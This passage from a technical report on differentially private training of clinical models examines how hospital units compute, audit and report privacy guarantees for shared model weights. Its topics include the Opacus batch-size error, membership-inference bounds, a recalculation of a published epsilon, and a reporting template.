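The Opacus error matters most for weight transfer because many clinical studies use this library. Opacus divides the noisy sum by an intended batch size that it calculates from the size of the dataset, so adding one patient can change the divisor and with it the amount of noise on every weight. The division is harmless if the unit fixes the batch size in advance. Cebere and colleagues consider the error a violation for small datasets and say the problem shrinks as datasets grow.

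Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*. They calculate that the guarantee weakens as the number of weights increases, and that it can fall well short of the stated one even with large datasets. It weakens because each weight gives the attacker another sample of the noise. Suppose a unit with 500 patients divides by exactly a fifth of its patient count, so that one more patient changes the noise level by 0.2%. An attacker who knew all the records could measure the noise level to within about 0.04% from 52,000 weights and 50 training steps, and could easily tell whether the extra patient was included.

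This attacker sees every training step and knows everything except whether one patient took part, so the danger to real patients is probably small. Wang and colleagues measured leaks above the stated guarantee in four published implementations, but only on small datasets, because larger tests took too much computation. The remedy takes almost no effort. The unit can choose a round number for the divisor and a fixed sampling rate before it looks at its data. It can also treat the number of patients as public and state a guarantee for replacing one patient with another, though the privacy accounting must then use that definition too.

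### Releasing only the final weights

Privacy accounting commonly assumes that an attacker sees every training step, so it may overstate patients' privacy loss when a unit sends only its final weights.

Researchers have proved that it does for some simple models. Neural networks are harder to analyse, and the theoretical evidence is mixed. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) cites one paper on networks of this general kind with "no privacy amplification" in its title, and another whose title suggests that the privacy loss might level off.

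Attacks on real training runs show that actual leakage can come close to the stated privacy budget. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji et al., 2026) reviews audits in which researchers plant an odd example, such as a mislabeled image, and test whether the model reveals it. In a broad range of settings, these audits demonstrate a leak within about 30% of the epsilon computed by the privacy accountant. Similarly close results exist for attackers who see only the final model. Researchers choose planted examples that are easy to detect, so a typical patient is probably safer than these results suggest, though a very unusual patient may not be.

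Modi and colleagues also propose a defence that drops suspicious-looking examples during training. It leaves the formal guarantee unchanged, but existing attacks on the final model reveal almost nothing. They caution that better attacks may come. They also found that the filter's unequal effects were mild when minority groups were large enough or when it dropped few examples. A small hospital unit may meet neither condition, and the dropped examples could come from the patients with rare diseases whom the model already serves worst.

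A unit should therefore report the accountant's figure without a discount.

### Recalculating a published budget

Anyone who knows the training settings can check a stated epsilon. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues reported an epsilon of 2.88 for their pooled model of intensive care deaths. They also printed the settings behind it: a noise multiplier of 0.5, batches of 100 from 27,395 patients, five passes and a delta of 0.00001. That makes a sampling rate of 0.00365 and about 1,370 steps. The Rényi accountant then gives the following:

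| Order | Cost of 1,370 steps | Added by conversion | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 11.51 | 12.5 |
| 2.55 | 2.18 | 7.43 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 6.85 | 5.76 | 12.6 |

The middle row needs numerical integration, because the exact formula covers only whole orders. The tighter conversion rule lowers its epsilon to about 8.5.

These are upper limits, so a better accountant might find a lower value. A simple attack shows that it could not get down to 2.88. Suppose the attacker watches the noisy sum in the direction of one patient's gradient and says "member" if it ever exceeds 6.35 standard deviations of the noise. Without the patient, the chance of this in 1,370 steps is about 0.00000015. A patient whose gradient reaches the clipping limit is in about five batches and moves the sum by two standard deviations each time, which raises the chance to about 0.000034. The definition then requires

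$$e^{\varepsilon} \ge \frac{0.000034 - 0.00001}{0.00000015} \approx 160$$

and so epsilon is at least 5.1.

The software drew patients with replacement, which this calculation doesn't cover. If it had drawn them independently, the true epsilon for these settings would be between about 5.1 and 8.5. In the cycle, the hospital with 4,328 patients had a reported epsilon of 3.84. If it also trained for five passes with the same noise, the same two methods give an epsilon between 6.9 and 17.6.

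The paper may contain a misprint. A noise multiplier of 0.75 would give the pooled model an epsilon of about 3. If the printed multiplier is right, the pooled model still met the researchers' limit of 10, but the hospital in the cycle may not have. Either way, the small loss of accuracy is weaker evidence that a model can stay accurate under a strict privacy budget.

### What to state with the weights

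The error was discovered only because Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues published their settings, which many studies don't do. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues follow a practical guide under which studies should state the unit of privacy, the definition of neighbouring datasets, the accountant with its assumptions, and the guarantee of the final model. Near and colleagues describe further factors and common pitfalls in their guidelines for NIST.

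For weights that pass between hospital units, the statement should also mention other releases and patients who were in more than one unit. The unit with 5,000 patients might write:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Epsilon 3.1, delta 0.00001 |
| What it protects | All of one patient's data in this unit, added or removed |
| Training | Noise multiplier 1.1, sampling rate 0.02, 500 steps |
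| Batches | Each patient drawn independently, divisor fixed at 100 |
| Accountant | Rényi, with the standard conversion |
| Settings | Chosen on simulated data before training |
| Held-out patients | 600, used to set the alarm cut-off, with no guarantee |
| Starting weights | Random |
| Earlier releases | None from these patients |
| Overlap | 800 patients also in the emergency department's model (epsilon 1), so up to 4.1 in total |
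| Software | Library and version, with a secret random seed |

The receiving unit can recalculate the guarantee from the third, fourth and fifth rows, but it has to trust the overlap entry, which goes out of date as soon as another unit trains on the same patients. The hospital should keep the running total itself and check it before approving each release.
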